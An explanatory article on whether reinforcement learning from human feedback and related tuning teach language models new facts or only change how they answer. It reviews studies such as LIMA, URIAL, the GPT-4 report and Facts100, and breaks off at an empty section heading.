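# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback teach language models new facts, or only change how they answer?

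## How a model is trained, and what it means for it to know a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns most of its facts in the first and largest stage of training, by predicting very large amounts of text that people have written. Developers then tune the model, which is how they made assistants like ChatGPT. One tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and an algorithm makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF and other forms of tuning also teach the model facts or only change how it answers.

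The disagreement arises because a tuned model sometimes answers more questions about recent events correctly than the model it came from. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* using 18 facts that change over time, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. They tested two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data runs to about the end of 2023, with three wordings of each fact. Before tuning, the models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invented one for the rest. After tuning on example answers, they gave the 2023 answer for 25% and declined to answer 54%. Some of the gain may come from the wording, because the researchers gave the untuned models sentences to complete and the tuned models questions to answer.

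Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found a similar increase. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, the stated cutoff for the training data of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The untuned model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly. After they tuned it on multi-step question answering, it answered 32 correctly, although the tuning data contained nothing about the events.

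Neither of these tuned models had been trained on human preferences. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) scored models, including one that had been, on questions whose answers change from year to year, by word overlap with the correct answers. Against the answers for 2021, ChatGPT, which had gone through RLHF, scored 23.8 out of 100, and a GPT-3 model with the same cutoff scored 11.4. But ChatGPT may not descend from that GPT-3 model, so the two scores may not show the same model before and after RLHF.

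In other tests, tuned models recalled facts less accurately than untuned ones. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this for dated facts in every model family, with Google's Gemma 27B dropping from 55.16% to 44.11%. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a contest in listing facts from memory and scored 0.684 with the untuned Gemma 3 27B and 0.568 with the tuned one. On questions about the area of places, the tuned model did worse even when they gave both models the same prompt. So the gain to be explained appears with some models and some ways of asking, and the same kind of tuning can also make facts harder to retrieve.

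### The stages of training

Training begins with **pretraining**. The developer collects text, most of it from the web and written for other purposes. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The result is the **base model**. Some developers finish pretraining with a smaller, curated mix of text, whose dates can affect which year the model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo 2 openings such as "In 2021 there" and looked for the year at which the model became more likely to continue in the present or future tense than in the past tense. That year was 2021 or 2022 after the general web text, depending on model size, and 2023 or 2024 after the curated mix.

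All training after pretraining is called **post-training**. It usually starts with **supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model learns to reproduce written example answers, still by predicting the next token. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o.

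Lambert also shows how the answers change. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both the base model Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B name George W. Bush. The base model then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web metadata, while Tülu 3 405B adds Bush's dates in office and stops. Supervised fine-tuning can also determine which year a model gives as the current one. When van Adrichem and colleagues prompted the OLMo 2 base models to name the current year, the answers averaged between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, every prompt produced 2023, the most frequent year in the tuning data.

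Next, the developer collects **preference pairs**. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. In the early recipes the labellers were people, but many newer recipes use a language model for part of the work. The developer then uses these choices to train a **reward model**, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output changed to a single number, to give the preferred answer the higher number. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. At this point, any knowledge of the world that the labellers' choices revealed is in the reward model, and the assistant itself has not changed.

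The **reward step** comes next. The language model samples its own answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had at the start of the step. Without this penalty, the model tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. The penalty also makes it harder for an answer that the model almost never gave at the start to become common. The new information in this step is in the scores, since the algorithm does not train the model to reproduce the text of the prompts.

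Two other methods now do part of this work. **Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor sampling. It adjusts the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This matters for learning facts because the pairs can include answers written by a person or another model, so the language model can train on words it might never have produced. The other method keeps the sampling but replaces the reward model with a **correctness reward**, a score based on whether the answer matches a known correct one or passes a check, as with a mathematics problem. The model then gets information from the developer's answer key, one score at a time. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts for this. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, used far more, but by Lambert's figures its reinforcement learning still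 took only about 5% as much computing time as its pretraining.

### Two senses of RLHF

Strictly, RLHF is only part of this sequence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against that reward model, after a preliminary pretraining step. Only the last of these three RLHF steps changes the language model. The term is also used loosely for post-training as a whole. This usage dates from early 2023, when ChatGPT had just made RLHF famous and, as Lambert recounts, most of the interest in post-training was in RLHF.

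Part of the dispute is about what counts as RLHF. Some people who say that it teaches facts are referring to supervised fine-tuning on example answers, while others who deny this are referring to the reward step, so their claims are compatible. Supervised fine-tuning can expose a model to new facts. An example answer written in late 2024 may state that Paris hosted the last Summer Olympics, and the model trains on that sentence much as it trained on web pages. Experiments are needed to show how reliably the model retains the fact and whether it can use it in other contexts. It is harder to say whether the reward step teaches facts, because there the model trains on scores for answers that it wrote itself.

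### Stored, accessible and expressed facts

Suppose someone asks a model whose training text ends in late 2023 which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The right answer as of that date is Tokyo, which held the Games in 2021.

The model **stores** the fact if its weights hold it in a form that can be recovered by an unusual prompt, hundreds of repeated samples, or a direct reading of the network's internal activity. The fact is **accessible** if the model normally gives it in reply to the plain question. It is **expressed** in a particular answer if that answer contains "Tokyo".

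A model can store the fact that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics and still answer "Rio de Janeiro", the host in 2016, for instance because more of its training text treats Rio as the latest host. Llama 2 behaves similarly. Its stated cutoff is September 2022, but Zhao and colleagues found that its answers best fit the facts of 2019. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. Tuning it on 5,000 other questions with 2022 answers, chosen because the model already got them right in some of its samples, raised the score to 27.9. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five examples to the prompt raised it to 27.4 without changing the weights. The score against whichever year's answer fitted best hardly moved (55.9 before the tuning, 55.4 after), so the model was right about some year about as often as before, and the tuning had mostly changed which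 year. Ordinary supervised tuning did not have this effect, since Tülu 2, a version of the same model tuned that way, scored 16.2 against the 2022 answers.

A model can also come close to producing a fact but decline to answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that when a model outputs "unsure", the correct answer is often among its highest-ranked tokens. The 54% refusal rate of the tuned OLMo 2 models therefore does not establish what those models store. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well candidate answers can be ranked from a model's internal activity and from its outward behaviour. Across three models, the internal ranking revealed more knowledge, by a relative 40% on average. But ranking is easier than recall, so a model whose activity favours Tokyo over Rio when given both names may never produce Tokyo by itself.

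Here, a **new fact** is one that no method could recover from the model before a training stage but some method can recover after it. It is hard to show that no method could recover a fact. Khalil and Mourad sampled 8 to 12 answers to each of 100 questions about areas and counted a question as within reach if at least one answer was right. Other researchers call this measure **pass@k**, where k is the number of samples. The base Gemma 3 27B reached 95 of the questions and the tuned version reached 69. Khalil and Mourad conclude in one place that the tuned model forgot facts, and in another that the facts became extremely rare in its output. A dozen samples are too few to tell which happened. Likewise, a fact that appears only after tuning may be new, or the base model may have produced it too rarely for it to show up in the samples.

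### Cutoffs and labels

A **stated cutoff** is the date after which the developer says the model has no training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists the dates that developers publish for recent models, which range from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 30 April 2026. Some developers publish none. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the stated date may refer to pretraining only, while preference data collected later adds a little newer information. The **effective cutoff** is the date up to which the model's answers on a subject are current. It can differ considerably from the stated cutoff, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found for several models in *LLMLagBench*.

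The **label** is the answer that a test set counts as correct. For many questions, the label is correct only for a limited time. Zhao and colleagues therefore attach a start and an end to every answer, so that an answer *a* to a question *q* is correct at time *t* only if *t* falls between the two. For the Olympics question, Rio is correct from August 2016 to July 2021, Tokyo from then to July 2024, and Paris after that. A test set written in 2023 has the label Tokyo. If nobody revises it, Tokyo is now an **outdated label**, and a model that answers "Paris" today will be marked wrong. A model's reply also has an **answer date**, the period in which it is correct, whether or not the question mentions a year. For "Rio", that period is 2016 to 2021.

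### What could explain the gain

Suppose that a base model fails the Olympics question and its tuned version passes. There are three main explanations.

- The tuning added the fact, through example answers, preference pairs or rewards, and no method could have recovered it from the base model.
- The base model already stored the fact, and the tuning made it accessible, for instance by teaching the model to answer questions or to prefer its latest information.
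- The label no longer matches the world, so the score reflects how close the model's answer date lies to the date of the answer key. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leaning towards outdated benchmark answers and GPT-4o-mini towards current ones.

A model may also guess, or infer a recent answer from older knowledge. The International Olympic Committee awarded the 2024 Games to Paris in 2017, so a model with no text from after 2023 can answer "Paris" if its prompt gives the year as 2025. One question from Raghavendra and colleagues is who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The answer is Miley Cyrus with "Flowers", which came out that January and was a worldwide hit before the model's cutoff in March. Guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions. In *NeoQA* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo stayed above the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions about news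 it had not seen, probably because common sense rules out some options.

Further training can improve such inferences. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes six models that were pretrained further on newer text, then tested on questions drawn from pages published after all of that text. Five of the six improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but the training data can't have included any article about the events in the questions.

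## The case that human feedback only changes how a model answers

Some researchers hold that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training adds almost no facts. In their view, post-training determines the format and tone of the model's answers, and how readily it answers or declines. If a tuned model names the latest Olympic host and its base model does not, they would say the base model must already have stored the name. This claim covers RLHF in the loose sense, and it is easier to defend for the reward step alone.

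### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

This view is usually called the **superficial alignment hypothesis**, a name introduced in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They propose that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely" during pretraining, and that alignment, by which they mean post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Web text ranges from forum quarrels to patient explanations, and on this hypothesis tuning mainly gets the model to produce the explanations. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a small number of examples should therefore be enough for tuning.

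"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were mostly in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, called LIMA, with five other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 on 43% of the prompts, Google's Bard on 58%, and OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, on 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

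In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness. More varied prompts and better-written answers raised the grades, but adding more examples of the same kind did little to raise them.

The result is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge. A thousand examples can't contain the answers to most of 300 unrelated prompts, so LIMA must have drawn most of what it said from pretraining. But the crowd workers picked the answer they preferred, and their preferences don't show whether its facts were correct. The comparison with DaVinci003 also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two systems were built on different base models.

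### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) compared base models with their tuned versions, such as Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat. They measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed given the same preceding text. Both models ranked the same token first at most positions. Most of the differences were in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, according to *URIAL*, a workshop version of the same work. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly teaches the language style of an assistant and that the base model already has most of the useful knowledge.

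But an average over all positions is a weak test for facts. The name of an Olympic host is only one or two tokens in an answer of perhaps a hundred, so tuning could change many such names and the two models would still agree at almost every position. The preceding text can also help the base model pick the right name. After a sentence that mentions Games postponed to 2021, it may rank "Tokyo" first even if it answers "Rio de Janeiro" when asked directly.

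In their second experiment, Lin and colleagues did not change the model's weights. Instead, they put the same prompt before every question to a base model, a method they named URIAL. The prompt contained a general instruction and as few as three example answers in an assistant's style. On 1,000 test prompts from nine existing datasets, a base model prompted this way sometimes matched or outperformed versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, especially when the base model was strong. Three examples of style can hardly supply the facts for a thousand questions, so the facts in the good answers must have been in the base model already, and the prompt made them accessible.

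*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* later reported that URIAL still did worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a standard test of assistants, and that the gap was larger with more capable base models. Adding more high-quality examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. The remaining gap could be due to instruction-following skill, knowledge, or both, since MT-Bench does not measure factual recall separately.

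### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the main early source comparing one model before and after tuning. OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, ranging from law school admission to wine theory. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, and these averages match the individual scores in the report's appendix. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. The report uses "RLHF" loosely, since the tuning also included example answers.

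Scores on individual exams changed more than the averages, in both directions. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its score rose from 20% to 32% on a mathematics competition, the AMC 12, and fell from 90% to 76.7% on microeconomics. But these exams have only 25 and 30 questions, so the changes amount to three and four answers. Scores on the longer exams in factual subjects changed less. A medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, while three wine exams with roughly 300 to 400 questions each rose by 1.7 to 3 points.

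This is good evidence that RLHF did not add much general knowledge to GPT-4, but weaker evidence about recent events. The exams mostly test settled knowledge, so a model that had learned a few hundred news items from its tuning data would score about the same. OpenAI says that both the pretraining and the post-training data contain a small amount of material from after September 2021, when most of the pretraining data ends. The questions are also multiple-choice, so they test whether the model can recognise the right answer. A tuned model may differ more from its base model when it has to produce the answer itself. OpenAI did not compare the two models on the free-response questions because its method of sampling answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

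The result was different on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions are designed to draw out popular falsehoods. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the proverb is among the wrong options. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 did much better after RLHF.

The TruthfulQA gain has two possible explanations. The proverb and its correction probably both appeared many times in the pretraining data, and the base model often gave the proverb because it predicts likely text. RLHF may have taught it to give the correction instead, which is a change in how it answers. Alternatively, the tuning data may have included some of the TruthfulQA questions, or corrections of the same falsehoods, and the model may have learned the answers from them. OpenAI says it did not check the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. It didn't check for exam questions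 either, though it considered overlap unlikely because the RLHF dataset is so much smaller than the pretraining data. Without a check, the TruthfulQA gain isn't evidence for either side.

OpenAI also compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The base model was right about as often as the probabilities it gave its answers implied. After post-training, those probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. Together with the nearly equal exam averages, this suggests that post-training can considerably change the probabilities a model gives its answers while its knowledge stays about the same.

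### Facts that become harder to recall

If tuning only changes access to stored facts, it should sometimes make them harder to retrieve. Lin and colleagues gave an early possible example on their project page, *Tuning-Free Alignment Methods*, under a heading about how supervised fine-tuning might cause a model to forget things it had learned.

The contest entry by Khalil and Mourad, from October 2026, has the most detailed recent figures. They call the loss of recall the **instruction tax**. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6836 and the tuned version scored 0.5681, but they used different methods to get answers from each. They gave the base model several complete sentences, such as one stating the area of Lake Victoria, followed by a similar unfinished sentence, and kept the answers that recurred across 64 to 256 samples. They asked the tuned model questions through its chat interface,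 had it check each candidate answer, and selected the final answers with a separate statistical procedure. The difference of 0.116 therefore reflects both the models and the methods.

Khalil and Mourad also ran the base model's system on both versions of four models, so that only the weights differed. The table shows how much lower the tuned version scored in the contest, and how many of the 100 area questions each version answered correctly in at least one sample.

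| Model | Loss in contest score with tuned weights | Area questions within reach, base model | Area questions within reach, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84 | 47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.016 | 90 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82 | 77 |

About three quarters of the original difference remains for Gemma 3 27B, but it disappears for Gemma 2 27B. So the tax depends on how the developer tuned the particular model.

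The results for Mistral-Nemo and Gemma 2 show most clearly why lower recall suggests that a model's access to facts has changed. On the area questions, the most frequent answer from the tuned versions, used through the chat interface, was correct 8 percentage points less often than that from the base models. Yet the correct answer still appeared in the samples for almost as many questions, so the tuned models had kept most of these facts but gave them less often. A developer has no reason to teach a model wrong areas for lakes, so this was presumably a side effect of training it to behave as an assistant. If tuning can make a model give a stored fact less often, it can presumably also make it give one more often. The score on recent events could then rise even though the model has learned nothing about them.

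With Gemma 3, many correct answers disappeared from the samples. The model may have lost those facts, or it may now give those answers very rarely. So the instruction tax fits the view that tuning changes access to stored facts, but it does not rule out that tuning also changes what the model stores.

The contest entry also leaves other factors uncontrolled. Khalil and Mourad compared base models with finished tuned models, so the loss could come from supervised fine-tuning, the reward step or any other part of post-training. For the area questions, they reported each model's score with the wording that worked best for it on the same 100 questions, which favours models whose scores vary a lot with the wording. Nearly a fifth of the contest's questions have no correct answer, and a model gets full marks on these for giving no answer, so a change in how readily it answers can change its total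 score. The contest also does not score recent facts separately, so if a model lost access to thousands of old facts and learned some new ones during the same tuning, the results would show only the loss.

### Readiness to answer

A change in how a model answers can lower its score even when it makes fewer false statements. In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's models as fact-checkers on 300 statements from before September 2021, half of them true and half false. The models had to reply "true", "false" or "unclear". The researchers asked about each statement five times, took the most frequent reply, and counted "unclear" as wrong.

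GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% in the March 2023 version to 74.6% in the June 2023 version, mostly because it marked more true statements "unclear" (42, up from 9). It did slightly better on false statements, accepting 21 as true, down from 27, and marking 12 "unclear", down from 19. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right about 90% of the time in March and 91% in June.

When Mirza and colleagues removed the "unclear" option, the June version did considerably worse on the statements it had previously marked "unclear" than on the others. It had therefore tended to choose "unclear" where it was more likely to be wrong. It may have stored many of these facts weakly, and a small change in policy can determine whether a model gets a weakly stored fact right.

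The comparison shows how a change in a model's readiness to answer affects its score, but how the two versions' training differed is unknown. Both had already gone through post-training, so the comparison does not show what RLHF does to a base model.

The same policy can have a larger effect on questions about recent events, which models are least likely to answer directly. All the versions did worse on 300 further statements from after September 2021, and the June version of GPT-4 had the steepest drop. Some tuned models decline almost all such questions. Raghavendra and colleagues left Meta's tuned version of Llama-3-8B out of one experiment because it refused questions about events after its cutoff, and their attempts to train the refusals away damaged its other behaviour. Relaxing a policy like this could raise a model's score on recent events without adding any facts.

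### What a small number of examples can show

The main objection is that the evidence from LIMA and URIAL concerns how little tuning a model needs, which doesn't settle how much tuning can do. A thousand examples may be enough to teach an assistant's style, but a model could still learn more than that from the million examples in a recipe like Tülu 3. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that the studies with few examples show that superficial methods work to a certain degree, but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

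Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by tuning models on growing numbers of examples. On mathematics and multi-step questions, errors of style and format stopped falling after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising. Across the tasks they studied, accuracy *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* is a constant fitted to each case. They also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems and the other copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24%. A preference test like the one in *LIMA* can therefore miss a large difference in correctness.

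These results weaken the claim that tuning teaches only style, but they don't show that it teaches facts. Solving school mathematics is a skill, and a model can improve at it without learning anything new about the world. Only the separate test on recent news events directly measures whether the model learned facts. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning throughout and left RLHF for later work.

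Part of the disagreement is over the word "almost". Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, while Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether models learn it "entirely" there. A few hundred facts learned during tuning would refute the stronger claim but not the original one. This difference matters a great deal for questions about recent events, where only a few hundred facts may be in dispute.

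Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the hypothesis means. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a performance level *δ* as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level:

*C*(*T*, *δ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *δ* }

They then define *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) in the same way, for programs that can also use a model's weights *θ*. The difference, *C*(*T*, *δ*) − *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many tasks of practical interest, *C*(*T*, *δ*) is large but *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) is small when *θ* comes from a pretrained model. A short program can consist of a few training examples, a small set of changed weights or a good prompt, so the results of Zhou and Lin are also evidence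 for the hypothesis.

No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and measured them. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Reaching the best performance with base models typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while far shorter programs reached the same level with post-trained models. On these tasks, post-training made an ability already within the base model's reach much easier to use.

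They did not test factual recall, and a small program can still hold many facts. The sentence "Paris hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics." takes 38 bytes as plain text, so 151 kilobytes would hold nearly 4,000 sentences of that length. Even if tuning adds very little information compared with pretraining, that could cover the main news of a year.

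## The case that human feedback brings in new facts, including recent events

Developers often collect tuning data later than the web text they use for pretraining, so some researchers think post-training can give a model recent facts as well as a style. In their view, a tuned model that names Paris as the latest Olympic host may have learned this from people who wrote or rated answers after the Games. This claim concerns RLHF in the loose sense, and most of the evidence for it comes from supervised fine-tuning.

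### What developers say about their tuning data

OpenAI states in a single footnote that GPT-4's tuning data contains some material from after September 2021, but doesn't give the amount or the dates. It also writes in the main text that GPT-4 generally lacks knowledge of later events, so the model probably learned only a little from the newer material.

According to Meta's model card for Llama 2, the pretraining data ends in September 2022, but some of the tuning data is as recent as July 2023. If both dates are right, the tuned model could have learned news from those ten months only through tuning.

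Most developers publish a single cutoff date, so it is unclear whether that date also covers the tuning data. Pęzik and colleagues list developers' dates for 23 models, and only AI21's Jamba Large 1.7 has more than one (March and August 2024, from different documents). *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2024 release notes as evidence that closed models can include data from after their official cutoffs.

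*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that preference data can add information from after a model's cutoff date. A model that has picked up later news this way will look like a better forecaster than it is. The paper cites no source for this claim and doesn't measure the effect. It does cite a 2024 remark by Halawi, who has also tested language models as forecasters, but only for the general point that a cutoff date doesn't guarantee a model knows nothing later. The claim about preference data is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular model learned a fact this way.

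### How a recent fact could enter the model

The most direct way to teach a model a new fact is to train it on an example answer that states the fact. A person who knows the news can write the answer, as can another language model with a later cutoff. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, to write part of the tuning data for Llama-3-8B, whose cutoff is seven months earlier. GPT-4o was restating facts from an existing set of questions, so it probably added no news. But a model trains on whatever its examples contain, including mistakes. One sample from this data gives Shirley Temple's government position as Chief of Staff, while the original answer is Chief of Protocol.

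Preference pairs can also contain recent text. Direct preference optimisation on a pair in which "Paris" is preferred to "Tokyo" makes the word "Paris" more probable. Training with a reward model can make "Paris" common only if the assistant already gives that answer sometimes.

A labeller can add a fact without writing anything. Suppose a labeller in 2025 is comparing two answers about which city last hosted the Summer Olympics, one naming Tokyo and the other Paris. The labeller looks it up and marks "Paris" as better. That choice gives the model a fact that was current on the day of the search, and that the labeller may not have known before. This works only if labellers check, because a labeller in a hurry may prefer the longer or more confident answer, and the model could then learn an outdated or false fact from the pair.

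Post-training can also teach a model facts about itself, such as its name and its developer. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an early version of the model begins its reply to a question about cheap cigarettes by describing itself as an AI model developed by OpenAI. A base model is unlikely to describe itself this way, because its training text comes from many writers and few of them are AI models. These facts are probably the clearest example of what post-training adds, but they show little about whether it can teach recent events, because a developer can repeat them across thousands of examples.

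Models do not always learn even facts of this kind. When Pęzik and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, although OpenAI's stated date is July 2024. September 2021 was also GPT-3.5's cutoff, so the model may have learned the date from web text about ChatGPT.

### Whether a model learns the facts it is tuned on

Early experiments suggested that fine-tuning was a poor way to teach facts. In the best known, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model learns unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts it already stores, and that tuning on unfamiliar facts can make it invent more answers. A likely reason for the invented answers is that the examples train the model to answer without stored facts to draw on, and it then does the same with other questions.

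O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that learning a fact depends heavily on how the training data presents it. They tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Before tuning, the model answered only 4% of their questions correctly, so almost any later success had to come from the tuning.

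They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new in both cases. Some asked for the fact, and others required the model to use it, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

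O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. The strict grade required the right conclusion (the vessel would melt), while the lenient grade also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact. After training on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so the models could often recite a fact that they couldn't use. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated statements for eight times as long did not consistently improve results on the questions that required using the fact.

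In the main experiment, the researchers taught the model twenty facts one after another and then asked about the first nineteen. By the strict standard, it answered 1% of these questions correctly when taught with repeated statements and 46% when taught with varied examples. A further experiment showed that how well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how they taught the later ones. After ten more facts, the model still gave the earlier fact in 44% to 48% of its answers if they had taught those ten with varied examples, and in 8% to 9% if they had used repeated statements. How they had taught the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

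Part of this effect may come from the size of the weight changes, because repeating one sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not correct for this. Developers also mix many kinds of examples in one training run instead of teaching one fact at a time. Still, the results suggest that a single mention of the latest Olympic host in the tuning data may not be enough for the model to keep the fact and use it elsewhere. The model is more likely to keep and use news that many example answers mention in different ways.

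One version of the experiment was closer to the reward step. The model wrote its own answers, and a copy with the fact in its prompt supplied its own probabilities for every next token. After training to match these probabilities, the model scored 27% or 31% on the earlier facts, depending on the method. When the copy wrote the answers in advance, the score was 13%. A model can therefore learn a new fact while training on its own answers, but these probabilities contain far more information than the single score an answer gets in RLHF.

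O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model can keep traces of a fact it no longer gives. In 54 cases, a model taught with repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact after the full sequence, and most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Teaching the earlier fact had made its statement more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. So when a tuned model fails a question about recent news, its tuning data may still have contained the answer.

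### Facts100: one hundred news events

Raghavendra and colleagues wrote a dataset, Facts100, of questions about 100 real news events from after March 2023. Llama-3-8B improved from 8 correct answers to 32 on these questions, which cover entertainment, sport, business, politics and science. Each event has a direct question and a two-step question that builds on it. For example, the two-step question about Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 asks who the singer's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

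The first tuning used 2,700 questions from an older dataset and no news. Each question came with an answer that recalled a relevant fact and then reasoned step by step. This tuning improved results on the direct questions and also raised the number of correct two-step answers from 12 to 27.

Raghavendra and colleagues then gave the news to both the base model and this tuned model in several ways. They trained the models further on the plain text of the events, tuned them on the direct questions with replies that gave the event and the answer, or put the event in the test prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 questions of each kind the models answered correctly.

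| News supplied | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Tuned model, direct | Tuned model, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Further training on the text of the events | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Tuning on direct questions and answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event placed in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The scores of 65 and 81 on the direct questions overstate the learning, because the models had been tuned on those questions. The two-step questions are a better test because they were not in the tuning data. On these, tuning on the news raised the base model's score from 12 to 37 and the tuned model's from 27 to 55. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can add recent facts to a model in a form it can use.

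Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that tuning a model for reasoning prepares it to learn new facts better, but the table supports this less clearly. Tuning on the news added 25 correct two-step answers for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-tuned model. It added 57 correct direct answers for the base model and 49 for the reasoning-tuned model. The reasoning-tuned model finished higher mainly because it started higher. It did correct a somewhat larger share of the questions it had previously got wrong, but with 100 questions of each kind, small differences may be due to chance.

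A gain on questions about recent events after RLHF is not enough to show that a model learned new facts. On the direct questions, the tuned model that had seen no news answered 32 correctly, and the base model that had trained on the text of the events answered 35. Someone with only these two scores could not tell which model had trained on the news.

Part of the gain without news in the prompt probably came from learning how to answer questions. Even with the event in its prompt, the base model answered only 49 direct questions correctly, while the tuned model answered 86. If the base model was equally unreliable at giving facts it had stored, the same proportional improvement would raise its score without news from 8 to about 14. This is a rough estimate, since recalling a fact from the weights is harder than reading it from a prompt. The rest of the rise to 32 could come from better recall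 or from guessing. Guessing would also explain why the base model did slightly better on the two-step questions, which require more knowledge, than on the direct ones.

### Higher scores on claims from after the cutoff

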